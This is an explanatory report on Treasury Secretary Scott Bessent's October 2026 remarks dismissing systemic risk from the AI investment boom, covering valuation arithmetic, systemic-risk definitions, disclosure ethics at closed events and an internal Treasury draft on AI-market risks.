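# Treasury Secretary Bessent's dismissal of AI bubble fears, October 2026

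## What did Bessent say, and what would a systemic problem be?

On 21 October 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told a closed conference of investors in New York that he saw no systemic problem in the boom in artificial intelligence (AI). Technology companies were borrowing and spending heavily to build data centres, which house the specialised computers that run AI models, and investors had bid up the companies' shares because they expected the spending to be profitable. By that autumn some of those investors were asking whether AI shares had become a bubble, with prices well above what the companies' future earnings could justify. They compared the boom with the dotcom bubble, in which internet and telecoms shares rose in the late 1990s and collapsed from March 2000. They also worried about the debt behind the data centres. Bessent dismissed both concerns during a worldwide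 fall in technology shares, which *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) attributed to fears about AI spending.

Whether AI shares are overpriced is a separate question from whether a fall in their price would damage the financial system. Overpriced shares could fall a long way and hurt hardly anyone except their owners. A much smaller fall could do wide damage if the owners had bought with borrowed money and their lenders could not absorb the losses. US law gives Bessent, as Treasury Secretary, a specific duty to watch for damage to the financial system.

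### What he told the investors

JPMorgan Chase organised the conference with the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York anti-poverty charity founded by the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones. Nir Bar Dea, chief executive of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, interviewed Bessent for 30 minutes in front of several hundred finance executives and investors. Tickets started at $7,500. The organisers admitted no journalists, so public knowledge of the conversation comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to three attendees. Later accounts, including Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* and 金融界's longer Chinese-language article *贝森特淡化AI泡沫风险* (2026), rely on that report rather than on a recording or transcript.

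The quotations therefore depend on three people's memories or notes, but the Treasury has not disowned them. Its spokesperson complained about the accuracy of the press only in general terms, and defended the appearance on the ground that Bessent had already said all of it in public, which suggests that he did say what was quoted.

Most of the half-hour interview was about the US economy, and AI came up in the last part. When Bar Dea asked about it, Bessent said he was good at telling when a system had a problem. "I don't see a systemic problem," he said. In the accounts of the interview, he doesn't support this with a figure for the industry's debts or name the lenders who would take the losses if the boom failed. His record at spotting such problems matters because he offered his own judgement.

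That record is mostly in hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and the rich. Bessent worked for the investor George Soros in the 1990s and was in the firm's London office in 1992, when it made a very profitable bet that Britain could not hold the pound at its fixed rate against other European currencies. He had noticed that most British mortgages had floating interest rates. The Bank of England could defend the pound only by raising rates, which would quickly hurt millions of households, so the defence was unlikely to last. He later returned to Soros as chief investment officer, then founded and ran his own fund, Key Square Group (Brady, 2025). He became Treasury Secretary in January 2025.

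The pound trade is decent evidence that Bessent can see where a financial arrangement will fail. It is weaker evidence that he can tell when nothing will fail, as he claimed to in October. A trader who overlooks a fragile system misses only a chance to profit, while the same oversight by a finance minister can end in a banking crisis.

His other remarks were more about the industry than the financial system. He said the present boom was no Pets.com, referring to the online pet-supplies shop that went public just before the dotcom crash and soon failed. His argument was about profit, since he also described today's leading AI companies as among the most profitable businesses anywhere. The comparison is fair, but it only addresses whether the companies will survive, and a company can survive comfortably after its shares have lost most of their value.

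He added that extremely clever people, with nearly all their wealth in these companies, believed in the technology. Such founders have a strong reason to find out whether the technology works, so their belief is some evidence that it does, but it is much weaker evidence that the shares are worth their current price. Most founders got their shares when the companies were small and the shares cost almost nothing, so they will stay rich even if someone who bought last month overpaid. Their belief also doesn't protect a lender who has financed a data centre that nobody wants to rent.

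*AI投資燒出泡沫？* (黃, 2026) reports that Bessent also repeated his earlier forecast that AI would greatly raise American productivity (output per hour of work) and so speed up growth. Many people who fear a bubble agree with him. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation recorded on 12 November with fellow economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, Bernstein said the boom was probably a bubble, but he also expected AI to give productivity a significant, perhaps transformational, boost. Both can be true, because shareholders may do badly in a growing economy if competition keeps prices low and most of the gains go to AI companies' customers.

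Bessent's one concession was that AI companies and data centre operators had done a poor job of explaining the benefits to ordinary Americans. *贝森特闭门会向华尔街放话*, by 龙, also reports this. The criticism is political and bears only indirectly on the financial questions. If enough towns refuse data centres, the industry will grow more slowly than its investors expect.

### When a price is a bubble

How much slower growth matters to a share price is a question of arithmetic. A share is worth the cash that it will pay its owner over the years. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, because the owner could have earned a return on it in the meantime, and so each payout counts for less the further off it lies. Suppose that next year's payout is $D$, that payouts then grow at a rate $g$ every year for ever, and that investors require a return of $r$. The price is the sum

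$$P = \frac{D}{1+r} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{D(1+g)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots$$

Each term is the one before it multiplied by $(1+g)/(1+r)$. As long as growth stays below the required return, the terms shrink and the whole series adds up to something very simple:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{next year's payout}}{\text{required return} - \text{growth}}$$

If investors require a return of 8% and expect growth of 5%, the difference is 3% and a share is worth 33 times next year's payout. If they then lower their growth forecast to 4%, the difference becomes 4% and the share is worth 25 times the payout. A share due to pay $3 next year would fall from $100 to $75. A change of one percentage point in expected growth can therefore erase a quarter of the share's value without anyone panicking, defaulting or lying.

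The effect is strongest for companies that investors expect to grow quickly. If the payout had been expected to grow by 1% a year and the forecast fell to zero, the share price would have dropped by only an eighth. Interest rates affect the price through the same gap between required return and growth. If the required return rises from 8% to 9% and growth stays at 5%, the price again falls from 33 times the payout to 25. In October 2026 the US government was paying more than 5% a year on ten-year bonds, according to 董 in *贝森特“安抚华尔街*, and investors who can earn that from the Treasury will want a higher return from a technology company.

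None of these falls proves that there was a bubble. If 5% growth was a sensible forecast on what people knew at the time, then 33 was a sensible price, and the later fall is just what happens when the news is bad. To call the price a bubble, one has to show that no sensible forecast could have supported it. The formula helps here if one runs it backwards. A share that sells at 100 times next year's payout, with a required return of 8%, needs payouts to grow by 7% a year for ever. The US economy has grown by a little under 5% a year in money terms since 1990, so those payouts would in the end exceed the whole economy. (By this standard the 5% in the example above is already generous.)

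A young industry can, however, grow very fast for a while and then settle down, and people can reasonably disagree about how long AI's fast growth will last. Suppose a company's payouts rise by 20% a year up to the tenth year and by 4% a year after that. At a required return of 8%, its shares are worth about 78 times next year's payout. If the fast growth ends in the fifth year instead, they are worth about 42 times, nearly half the price gone even though the payouts in the first five years are the same. About four-fifths of the higher valuation comes from payouts after the tenth year.

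High profits this year and next therefore don't settle whether a company's shares are overpriced. Bessent's point about profitability concerns the nearest payouts, while most of the price depends on distant ones. Anyone who is certain that the boom is a bubble should be cautious for the same reason, since they can't see the tenth year either. Krugman, who has written about many financial crises, admitted he was surprisingly uncertain about this one. A real company that puts its cash into new data centres pays out little in the meantime, so its owners rely on later payouts even more heavily than in the example.

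### When a problem is systemic

The standard definition of systemic risk dates from the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when the governments of the G20 group of large economies asked three bodies how to recognise the institutions and markets that could bring down the rest. The three were the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Their joint paper of October 2009, *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments*, defined systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, which means jobs, output and trade.

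In this definition, "financial services" means the things the rest of the economy needs from finance, such as payments, loans and insurance. A stock market crash that makes shareholders poorer and leads them to spend less can cause a recession, but it is a systemic event only if banks and markets also stop providing these services.

When a fall in prices disrupts the financial system, the reason is usually leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets. In the earlier example, a share dropped from $100 to $75. An owner who paid for it with savings has lost $25, and the loss doesn't spread to anyone else. An owner who borrowed $80 of the $100 now owes more than the share is worth, so the lender stands to lose $5. If the lender had also borrowed most of its money, that $5 may be a large part of its own capital. The lender will then call in other loans and sell other assets. Those sales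 push down the prices of assets unrelated to the original share, which causes losses for other lenders.

When the dotcom bubble burst, prices fell a long way, but this chain was short. The Nasdaq index, which is heavy with technology shares, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. The US recession of 2001 lasted eight months. Telecoms companies defaulted on large debts and their lenders lost money, but the banks kept lending, and only 15 US banks failed in 2001 and 2002 combined. People had held most of the overpriced shares directly or through funds, without much borrowing, so the losses mostly stayed with those investors.

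In 2008, losses spread from American housing through the financial system to the wider economy. House prices had been in a bubble, and banks around the world held securities that depended on mortgages. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had roughly $30 of assets for each dollar of its own capital, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of its assets was enough to wipe out that capital. It also had to renew much of its borrowing every day. When Lehman failed in September 2008, lenders could not tell who would fail next and stopped lending to almost everybody, including sound companies that needed short-term loans to pay wages. More than 300 US banks failed from 2008 to 2010, and unemployment reached 10%.

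A financial system can also stop working when nobody thinks the asset being sold is overpriced. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, so many investors tried to sell US government bonds, the safest securities in the world, for cash at once that dealers could not handle the sales. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to buy more than $1 trillion of the bonds within weeks to get the market working again.

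Bessent's view of market trouble fits that last episode well. In March 2026, speaking about bond markets and the Strait of Hormuz, he said that markets go up and down, but that they need to stay "continuous and functioning", as Fortune (2026) reported. He thinks people panic when they can no longer find out what things are worth, for instance because a market has closed or a fund threatens to block withdrawals. This is a sensible test for a trader, and both 2008 and 2020 would have counted as trouble under it. But it is narrower than the 2009 definition and doesn't cover slow damage. The Tokyo stock market opened as usual throughout the 1990s, while Japanese banks held bad property loans and the economy stagnated. The test is also hard to apply to loans that never trade publicly, since they have no continuous price to interrupt.

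If this is what he meant in October, "I don't see a systemic problem" is a more modest claim than it sounds. It could mean only that markets were open and buyers and sellers were still finding each other, which was true. The Financial Times's sources did not report him explaining the phrase.

He came closer to an explanation a week later, in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC on 28 October. By then some bonds tied to AI had yields above 10%, a sign that investors wanted a high return for the risk of default. Much of the concern centred on the "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. According to 董, Bessent said that the Treasury was monitoring all of this and that he did not regard it as a problem at all, because the neoclouds were a small part of the whole. He added that deals were still going through, and that Meta,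 the owner of Facebook, had chosen to raise money by selling shares, which adds no debt.

This argument does concern the system, and it is reasonable. But size is only one of the three criteria for regulators in the 2009 paper. The other two are whether others could take over the service if an institution failed, and how closely its fortunes were tied to those of other institutions. Those ties did the damage in 2008. Subprime mortgages, the loans to riskier borrowers with which the crisis began, made up only about an eighth of US mortgage debt in 2007. The trouble came from who held them and how much borrowed money the holders had used. Judging whether the neoclouds are harmless would require the same information about their lenders.

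Bessent is unusually well placed to get this information because, as Treasury Secretary, he chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Congress set up the council after the 2008 crisis to look for dangers that no single regulator would notice. Its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main bank regulators. It can collect information from across the financial system and must report to Congress each year. A January 2026 letter to Bessent, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) has on its website, complained that the council had spent 2025 coordinating deregulation and urged it to act on the debt funding AI data centres.

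The council's strongest power is to place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires the votes of two-thirds of the members, including Bessent's as chair. The council therefore cannot use this power on an investment fund that lends to the AI industry unless Bessent agrees that there may be a systemic problem.

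## Why did it matter that he spoke at a closed event?

Bessent's vote on the council is one reason investors would pay to hear his private opinions. A fund that lends to data centres would like to know early whether he wants to put such funds under Federal Reserve supervision. Other investors care about the trade deals and sanctions he works on, or how much the Treasury plans to borrow. Someone who learns his view an hour before the rest of the market can trade at prices that don't yet reflect it, and the profit comes from whoever takes the other side.

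### The terms of entry

The organisers sold tickets from $7,500 and sponsor packages for up to $100,000, 金融界 reports. All the ticket money went to the charity. The other speakers included two of the best-known American hedge fund investors, Stanley Druckenmiller and Steve Cohen, according to Hedgeweek. The previous year's event drew nearly 700 people and raised $4 million, according to Robin Hood (2025).

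Bessent spoke at a charity event that was also an investor conference, although Mike Davis, who founded the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, defended him by saying it was only a charity event. Robin Hood, the organiser, calls it the Investors Conference and promises "investable insights and actionable ideas" on its web page. The 2025 agenda included two ten-minute slots for fund managers, each titled "Best Idea".

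Davis also said the country should encourage officials to speak at charity events. The federal ethics rule on fundraising, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), already lets an official give a speech about his work at a charity fundraiser if he doesn't ask for donations and his agency has decided that the event is an appropriate forum. In this case the agency was the Treasury, which Bessent runs.

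Janet Yellen, Treasury Secretary from 2021 to 2025, told the Financial Times that she had always made sure journalists were present at her speeches. She said that chairing the Federal Reserve earlier had taught her how unfair it looks when an official seems to give sensitive information to a few investors and not to their competitors.

The Treasury's spokesperson replied that Bessent, after 35 years in finance, knows what counts as material non-public information, and that he had already said everything in the interview publicly. The spokesperson also attacked the Financial Times for criticising an event that had raised more than $1 million for poor New Yorkers. Raising money for the poor is a good reason to hold the event, but it doesn't explain why journalists had to stay outside.

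Robin Hood's communications chief, Kevin Thompson, said the conference had been private for most of its history and had previously hosted serving government advisers and Cabinet members. Larry Kudlow spoke there in 2020, when he was President Trump's chief economic adviser, and Daleep Singh, a Biden administration official, spoke in 2024. So officials from both parties have spoken there privately. But both men were White House advisers without a Treasury Secretary's powers over banks, sanctions and government debt.

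### What the law forbids

"Material non-public information" is a term from insider trading law. The US Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important in deciding whether to trade. The importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A 10% chance that a share's price will halve is an expected loss of 5%, so it can matter more to an investor than a guaranteed change of 1%. OSHA's *Use of nonpublic information*, the US Labor Department's version of a government-wide rule, covers information that an employee learns through a federal job and knows, or should know, that the general public hasn't been told.

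An opinion can be material too if the person who holds it can act on it. Bessent's view on whether private lenders need closer supervision can be material because he can influence that supervision. His guess about next year's demand for AI chips is probably no better than that of the fund managers in his audience.

The *STOCK Act* (2012) confirmed that members of Congress and executive branch employees are not exempt from the ban on insider trading. It added that each executive branch employee owes the government and US citizens a duty of trust and confidence over material non-public information from the job. Bessent therefore may not trade on such information from the Treasury or tip off a friend who will.

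The Act has no rule about speaking to investors in private. Congress did consider the trade in "political intelligence", which the Act defines as information that someone gets directly from an official and then sells to a client who will use it to invest. But the Act only ordered a study of this trade, due within a year. It didn't require the sellers to register or officials to let journalists in.

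Insider trading law is also hard to apply to a speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Dirks v. SEC*, a person who passes on inside information breaks the law only by breaching a duty for some personal benefit, and a listener who trades on it is liable only if he knew, or should have known, of the breach. A Treasury Secretary who carelessly reveals a coming policy on stage and gets nothing for it has probably not broken this law, so a listener who leaves the room and buys shares probably has not either.

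A separate ethics rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of nonpublic information* (2018), comes closer to covering the case. It bars federal employees from furthering anyone's private interest through "knowing unauthorized disclosure". The meaning is clear enough for a junior official, but a department head largely decides what the department releases, so it is hard to say when his own disclosure would be unauthorised.

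If the chief executive of a listed company wants to tell a room of fund managers something material, the company must tell everyone else at the same time. The Securities and Exchange Commission introduced this rule, Regulation FD, in 2000, and it has no equivalent for the Treasury Secretary.

### The Federal Reserve's stricter rules

The Federal Reserve has rules on the same problem for the officials who set interest rates. Its *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026) dates from 2011, and the rate-setting committee reaffirmed it in January 2026. It tells officials to avoid, as far as possible, sharing their personal views on monetary policy with anyone who could profit from them, unless they have already expressed those views in public. They must also try not to give any profit-making organisation a "prestige advantage over its competitors", and must think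 carefully before accepting an invitation from one or speaking at a meeting closed to the public and the media.

The policy's examples suggest that a speech is generally fine if the event is widely attended, a non-profit body organises it, journalists are present and nobody is raising funds, but that a private meeting with a bank's selected clients to discuss monetary policy is not. The October conference was widely attended and a charity co-organised it, but the other organiser was the largest US bank, the event raised funds and no press could attend. The examples are guidance and not a complete list, so a Fed official might have been able to justify going, though with some difficulty.

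A Fed official could not have given the interview that day, because most of Bessent's half-hour was about the economy. Fed officials must keep silent about the economy and monetary policy around each rate-setting meeting, and the Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* page lists one such period from 17 to 29 October.

No equivalent policy binds the Treasury Secretary, as 龙 also notes. One reason may be that the Fed's most valuable secret is its interest rate decision, made eight times a year, so it is fairly easy to define what officials should keep quiet about and when. The Treasury's work has no such calendar. The Treasury also sells the government's debt to the investors whom a strict rule would keep at a distance, and Treasury Secretaries routinely meet them in private to hear how markets are working. But the Fed's policy also lets officials hold private meetings to gather information, if they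 keep any unpublished views on monetary policy to themselves. A similar Treasury policy could let Bessent hear from investors in private while requiring him to speak to them publicly.

The Treasury's defence addresses only part of what the Fed's policy covers. The policy lets officials repeat their public views, which is all Bessent did if he really had said it all before. But its rule on prestige applies even when the speaker says nothing new. JPMorgan could offer investors half an hour with the Treasury Secretary, which is good for its business whatever he tells them.

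### The tariff remarks of April 2025

Eighteen months earlier, Bessent had told investors something they did not already know at another closed JPMorgan event, an investor summit in Washington on 22 April 2025. The United States was then charging tariffs of 145% on Chinese goods, and China was charging 125% on American ones. The Fiscal Times' *Bessent Says Trade War With China Should ‘De-Escalate’ Soon* (2025) reports that Bessent said neither side could keep this up and that there would be a de-escalation in the "very near future". He added that this should give the markets "a sigh of relief".

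People in the room told Bloomberg what he had said, and its first report appeared at 11:55 that morning. The version still available, from later that day, is Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees China De-Escalation, Trump Says He’ll Play ‘Nice’* (2025). The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, jumped 35 points on the news to its highest level of the day so far, according to the market news site investingLive (2025). A few hours later, President Trump said publicly that the tariffs would "come down substantially".

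The index ended the day up 2.5%, but shares were already climbing before Bloomberg's report because investors were buying after a steep fall on Monday, as BusinessDay explains. The index had closed at about 5,158 on Monday, so a 2.5% rise is roughly 130 points, and the 35-point jump is only about a quarter of that. Newsday (2025) carried an account that placed the whole rise after the report, which overstates Bessent's effect.

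A quarter of that rise was still 35 points, or about 0.7% of the index. Someone in the audience who left the room and bought $100 million of index futures, which require only a small deposit, would have gained nearly $700,000 once the news was out. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. InvestingLive remarked on conspicuous buying all morning, but the rebound from Monday explains that just as well.

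Three days later the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) wrote to Bessent to ask who had attended, how long after his remarks Bloomberg reported them, and whether the Treasury had done anything to stop the audience from trading in the meantime. The delay matters most. If Bessent spoke at 11:50, hardly anyone had time to trade on what he said, but a speech at 10:00 would have given the audience almost two hours.

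The April remarks were material by any ordinary reading of the word. They came from one of the few people who could help bring the tariffs down, and the index jumped because investors thought them important. The episode also weakens the Treasury's assurance that Bessent can be trusted to know what is material, since he had good reason to expect his words to move prices.

### Were the October remarks new?

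Much of what Bessent said about AI in October was familiar, including his productivity forecast. But the Treasury claimed he had said all of it before, and published accounts of its reply don't mention an earlier speech or interview in which he ruled out a systemic problem. His public comments earlier that month were about a different worry. In International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), he criticises "alarmism" about AI and responds to calls for regulation.

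Investors can learn something from a repeated opinion if circumstances have changed. Technology shares were falling when Bessent spoke, and the audience learned that the fall had not changed his mind. A lender to data centres could reasonably have concluded that tighter supervision was not coming.

This would have been mildly good news for AI companies and their lenders, so prices should have risen when investors heard it, if they thought it important. They had heard it by the next morning, since 金融界 published its article at 2:40 a.m. New York time on 22 October, hours before the US stock market opened. The audience's head start was therefore at most the rest of Wednesday's trading and part of the night. Technology shares kept falling on Thursday, as Ruberry reports, and Meta's shares plunged after its investment spending overtook the cash its business brought in. A small lift from Bessent's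 words could have gone unnoticed in that market, but a jump like the one in April 2025 would have been hard to miss, and none of the accounts of the interview mentions one.

On this evidence, the Treasury is probably right that Bessent's AI remarks were not material. But a Treasury Secretary has more to reveal about the American economy, and nobody outside the room can check what he said about it because the attendees passed on only a few sentences. The Treasury could settle the matter by publishing a transcript.

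Bessent also faced less pressure to justify his view because the event was closed. With no journalists present, the only person who could press him on stage was Bar Dea, a hedge fund chief executive, and the occasion was a charity event. In the published accounts, Bessent offered him only his own judgement, but on CNBC a week later he gave a reason that other people can test.

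## What had Bessent and his own department said before?

Bessent had spoken publicly about AI all year, mostly as a race the United States had to win. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," he said in April 2026, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. The same month he put America's lead over China at only three to six months, in a Bloomberg story that the Miami Herald carried. Someone who believes both will see a slowdown in AI investment as a danger to the country and will be reluctant to say anything that might cause one.

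### The 1990s as a model

On 23 June he addressed the Economic Club of New York. His prepared text, *American Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century*, is about trade and national power and mentions AI once, in a list of industries that America must lead. He said more about AI that evening, probably when he took questions. *Treasury Has an Internal Report*, by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, reports that he praised the largest technology companies for investing $750 billion in AI that year. He then held up the productivity gains of the dotcom era as a target. "Could we do at least that?" he asked. "Can we do maybe more?" (NOTUS dates the speech to 25 June, but Bessent was already discussing it on television on the morning of the 24th.)

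He also described a recent meeting of the G7 group of large democracies, where other leaders had talked about AI safety and job losses. He said he told them that the biggest risk was China getting ahead, and added, "I think they were slightly stunned."

In the television interview, which CNBC (2026) transcribed, Bessent explained the economics behind the comparison. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, had just died. Bessent credited him with seeing that modern offices and the internet could let the economy grow quickly without inflation, and with therefore raising interest rates very little. A long expansion followed, and Bessent saw "a very good chance" of another.

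In June, Bessent hoped for a repeat of the 1990s, and in October he denied that one was under way. The statements are consistent, because he meant productivity in June and share prices in October. But the late 1990s had both a productivity boom and a stock boom. The Nasdaq collapsed even though the internet had helped American workers produce more.

It is also uncertain whether AI is raising productivity as the internet did. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted estimates that the economist Dean Baker made in the summer of 2026. Productivity grew by about 2.8% a year for four years in the late 1990s. Baker put the annual rate at 1.6% in the last quarter of 2025, 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and around 1% in the second. Over four years, 2.8% annual growth raises output per hour by nearly 12%, compared with 4% if the annual rate is 1%. Later figures were better, with the US Bureau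 of Labor Statistics reporting in November that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. Baker also estimated that productivity would have to grow by about 4% a year to produce the profits that share prices implied. If this rough estimate is right, even a return to the growth of the late 1990s would not justify the prices.

### The dangers he did recognise

Bessent did worry about some effects of AI on finance. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, traced his concern partly to the networks banks use to send each other money, some of which the Federal Reserve runs. The newest AI models are very good at finding weaknesses in software, and banks had become more afraid of an outage that would keep them from making payments.

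An outage like that would be systemic by the 2009 definition even if no asset lost value. Bessent therefore accepts that AI can threaten the financial system. In June he was worried about hacking, whereas the investors in October were worried about debt and share prices.

In August, Bessent suggested that AI companies should issue fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* The yield on 30-year US government bonds had recently reached 5.31%, the highest since 2007. The hosts explain that AI companies compete with the government for the same investors. Meta was paying well over 7% on a 40-year bond, so the Treasury had to offer more as well.

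Mallaby thought Bessent had this backwards, because the government was running a deficit of almost $2 trillion a year and its borrowing was raising interest rates for everybody, including AI companies. Both hosts still agreed with Bessent that AI bonds were probably raising rates a little.

His suggestion shows that he thought AI borrowing was large enough to affect what the government pays on its own debt. It doesn't contradict what he said on CNBC in late October, because he called only the neoclouds small, and Meta is a far richer company. But a company that followed his advice and borrowed for seven years instead of thirty would have to find new lenders much sooner, and it would be in trouble if they were no longer eager to lend.

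*Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans both raised anxieties about AI when Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. Bessent told the committee that Chinese firms were "distilling" closed American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. His remedy was more open-source AI from American developers, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026).

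### The Treasury analysts' draft

Career analysts in Bessent's own department, who stay on when administrations change, had written a more worried draft report on the risks of the AI market. NOTUS reported in July 2026 that it had obtained the draft, which the analysts had prepared for Bessent, new Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh, and other federal financial regulators. They had finished it weeks earlier and were waiting for formal approval to send it to those officials and eventually, NOTUS expected, to the public. NOTUS paraphrases the draft and gives no estimate of the possible losses, so it is hard to judge how good the analysis is.

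The analysts thought AI differed in some ways from the dotcom boom of the 1990s, which they attributed to speculation and too much debt. Many of the top AI companies are mature and profitable, with healthier balance sheets and more revenue behind their share prices. These strengths could soften a bust, if one comes at all.

The analysts saw a similarity to the dotcom era in how the boom might end. Funding for data centres could dry up, or the industry could fail to grow as fast as it had promised. They thought AI was vulnerable to both because a few firms increasingly dominate it, it relies heavily on money from private markets, and it has spent a great deal on data centres it will need only if growth continues.

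They also listed obstacles that could hold the industry back even if customers want its products, including electricity bottlenecks, shortfalls at the utilities, supply chain trouble and geopolitical tension. The owner of a data centre without power still has to pay interest while the centre earns nothing.

The analysts expected that if the boom failed, it would damage stock markets and private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-banks). It would also hurt cloud providers, chip makers, utilities and the companies that finance data centres. The analysts expected a period of weaker growth as firms cut spending and investors lost confidence, with less of an immediate crash than after the dotcom bubble.

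That forecast could be more serious than the eight-month recession of 2001 suggests, because prolonged slow growth can reduce output more than a short recession. An economy that grows by 1% a year instead of 2% is almost 5% smaller after five years than it would have been. Bessent's test of "continuous and functioning" markets would not detect this loss.

The analysts also found that small private investors own less of the AI boom than they did of the dotcom boom. They found this worrying because a long fall in AI would do more harm to large institutions that the financial system depends on. They expected the effects to reach big banks, hedge funds and private lenders.

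Whether they are right depends largely on how much these institutions have borrowed to hold AI assets, and NOTUS doesn't report what the analysts found about that.

A Treasury spokesperson told NOTUS that the draft's findings were unvetted and did not represent the department's policies or views. The spokesperson said the official position was that AI would be "a key driver of America's new Golden Age" and could bring unprecedented productivity gains. In NOTUS's account, the spokesperson didn't point to any mistakes in the draft, though it is reasonable to be cautious about a draft because senior officials may still find some. Hoping for large gains also doesn't answer the analysts' question of what would happen if the gains failed to arrive. The Treasury does not appear to have published the draft since.

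### What the stability council reported

Some of the draft's intended readers sit with Bessent on the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The council meets mostly in private, and the Treasury publishes a short summary, or readout, of each meeting. It met four times between January and September 2026.

On 25 March Treasury staff briefed the Financial Stability Oversight Council on the implications of increased investment in AI and on recent developments in private credit, according to the US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on March 25, 2026* (2026). The council's members "noted the resilience of the financial system" and voted unanimously to publish proposed guidance on when they would place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision. The readout of the next meeting, the US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on May 6, 2026* (2026),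 does not mention AI.

AI came up again on 15 July, the same month as NOTUS's report. The US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) lists a presentation on the council's AI working group and a discussion of what AI means for the labour and capital markets. It gives no conclusions from either the presentation or the discussion.

The last of the four meetings was on 29 September, three weeks before Bessent spoke to the investors. Treasury staff described trends in equity and debt markets. The US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), the readout of the meeting, concludes that the financial system "remains resilient and poised to support economic growth". The readout does not mention AI, though the staff may well have covered it when they discussed those markets.

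In October, Bessent nearly repeated his council's latest finding. His own staff prepared the briefing and he chaired the meeting, so the finding is not an independent check on him. The readout also includes no evidence for the word "resilient", such as an estimate of what banks would lose if AI borrowers defaulted.

The council does have a group working on AI, which Bessent announced in December 2025. Much of its work involves finding good uses of AI in banks and regulators and watching for the risks of adopting it. The group and the Treasury held four meetings with banks and technology firms, and the US Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* lists their themes as strategy, useful applications, cybersecurity and financial stability. The risk of a bank using AI badly is very different from the bubble-related risk of a bank lending too much to data centres.

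The emphasis on adoption fits what Bessent told the Economic Club of Dallas in February 2026. He said regulators were coming to see that "failure to adopt productivity enhancing technology is itself a risk", according to Rev's *Bessent at Economic Club of Dallas*. The argument has some merit, since a bank with outdated defences is easier to rob. But it makes the same officials responsible for both promoting a technology and warning about the investment boom around it.

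Such a warning would naturally appear in the council's annual report to Congress, whose 2025 edition came out on 11 December that year. The report noted that valuations in some markets were high relative to fundamentals and treated AI as both an opportunity and a risk, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Shifting Toward Growth-Centric Financial Stability Framework* (2025). FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) also restated the council's legal purposes, which include finding risks that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace". The council therefore cannot ignore the AI industry just because chip makers and data centre owners aren't banks.

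In July the council's members heard plans for its 2026 report. The report had apparently not appeared by early December, so the council had not published a detailed view of the year's AI investment.

### How far the draft contradicts Bessent

The analysts' draft supports much of what Bessent told the investors in October. He said that today's leading AI companies were nothing like Pets.com, and the analysts agreed that many of them were mature and profitable. He was describing the present when he said he saw no systemic problem, while the analysts described what would follow if growth disappointed or funding dried up. Both can be right, because a financial system can work well today and still be unable to absorb a particular loss next year.

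Bessent cited AI companies' profits as a reason to dismiss the comparison with the dotcom bubble. The analysts accepted that the companies were profitable but still found, in NOTUS's words, that they "pose significant risk to the entire system" if conditions change. They reasoned that AI firms are more deeply entrenched in the economy than the dotcoms were. The largest are also tied to each other and to several different markets, so trouble at one would spread.

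This also counts against Bessent's later argument on CNBC that the neoclouds were too small to be a problem, because the analysts considered ties as well as size, as the 2009 paper did.

Bessent may not have read the draft, but his department was answering questions about it in July. He doesn't mention it in the published accounts of the October interview. Investors who had paid to hear him would probably have liked to know that his own analysts were less comfortable than he was.

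Bessent has not publicly shown that lenders could take the losses, and NOTUS's account of the draft doesn't show otherwise. Settling the question would require finding out who has lent what to whom.

### The data the Treasury can demand

In a January 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Elizabeth Warren and three other Democratic senators asked Bessent to open a formal investigation of AI debt. They said it was hard to map where the losses would fall because the debt is scattered among banks, insurers and private credit funds, as loans, bonds and securities that bundle loans together. They asked him to confirm by 13 February that an investigation had begun. He had not done so by June, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026).

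The senators wanted him to use the Office of Financial Research, which Congress created within the Treasury in 2010, along with the council. The council can direct the office to collect data from banks and other financial companies. If a company refuses, the office's director can issue a subpoena, which a court can enforce. The director must first find in writing that the office needs the data for its work and consult the company's regulator.

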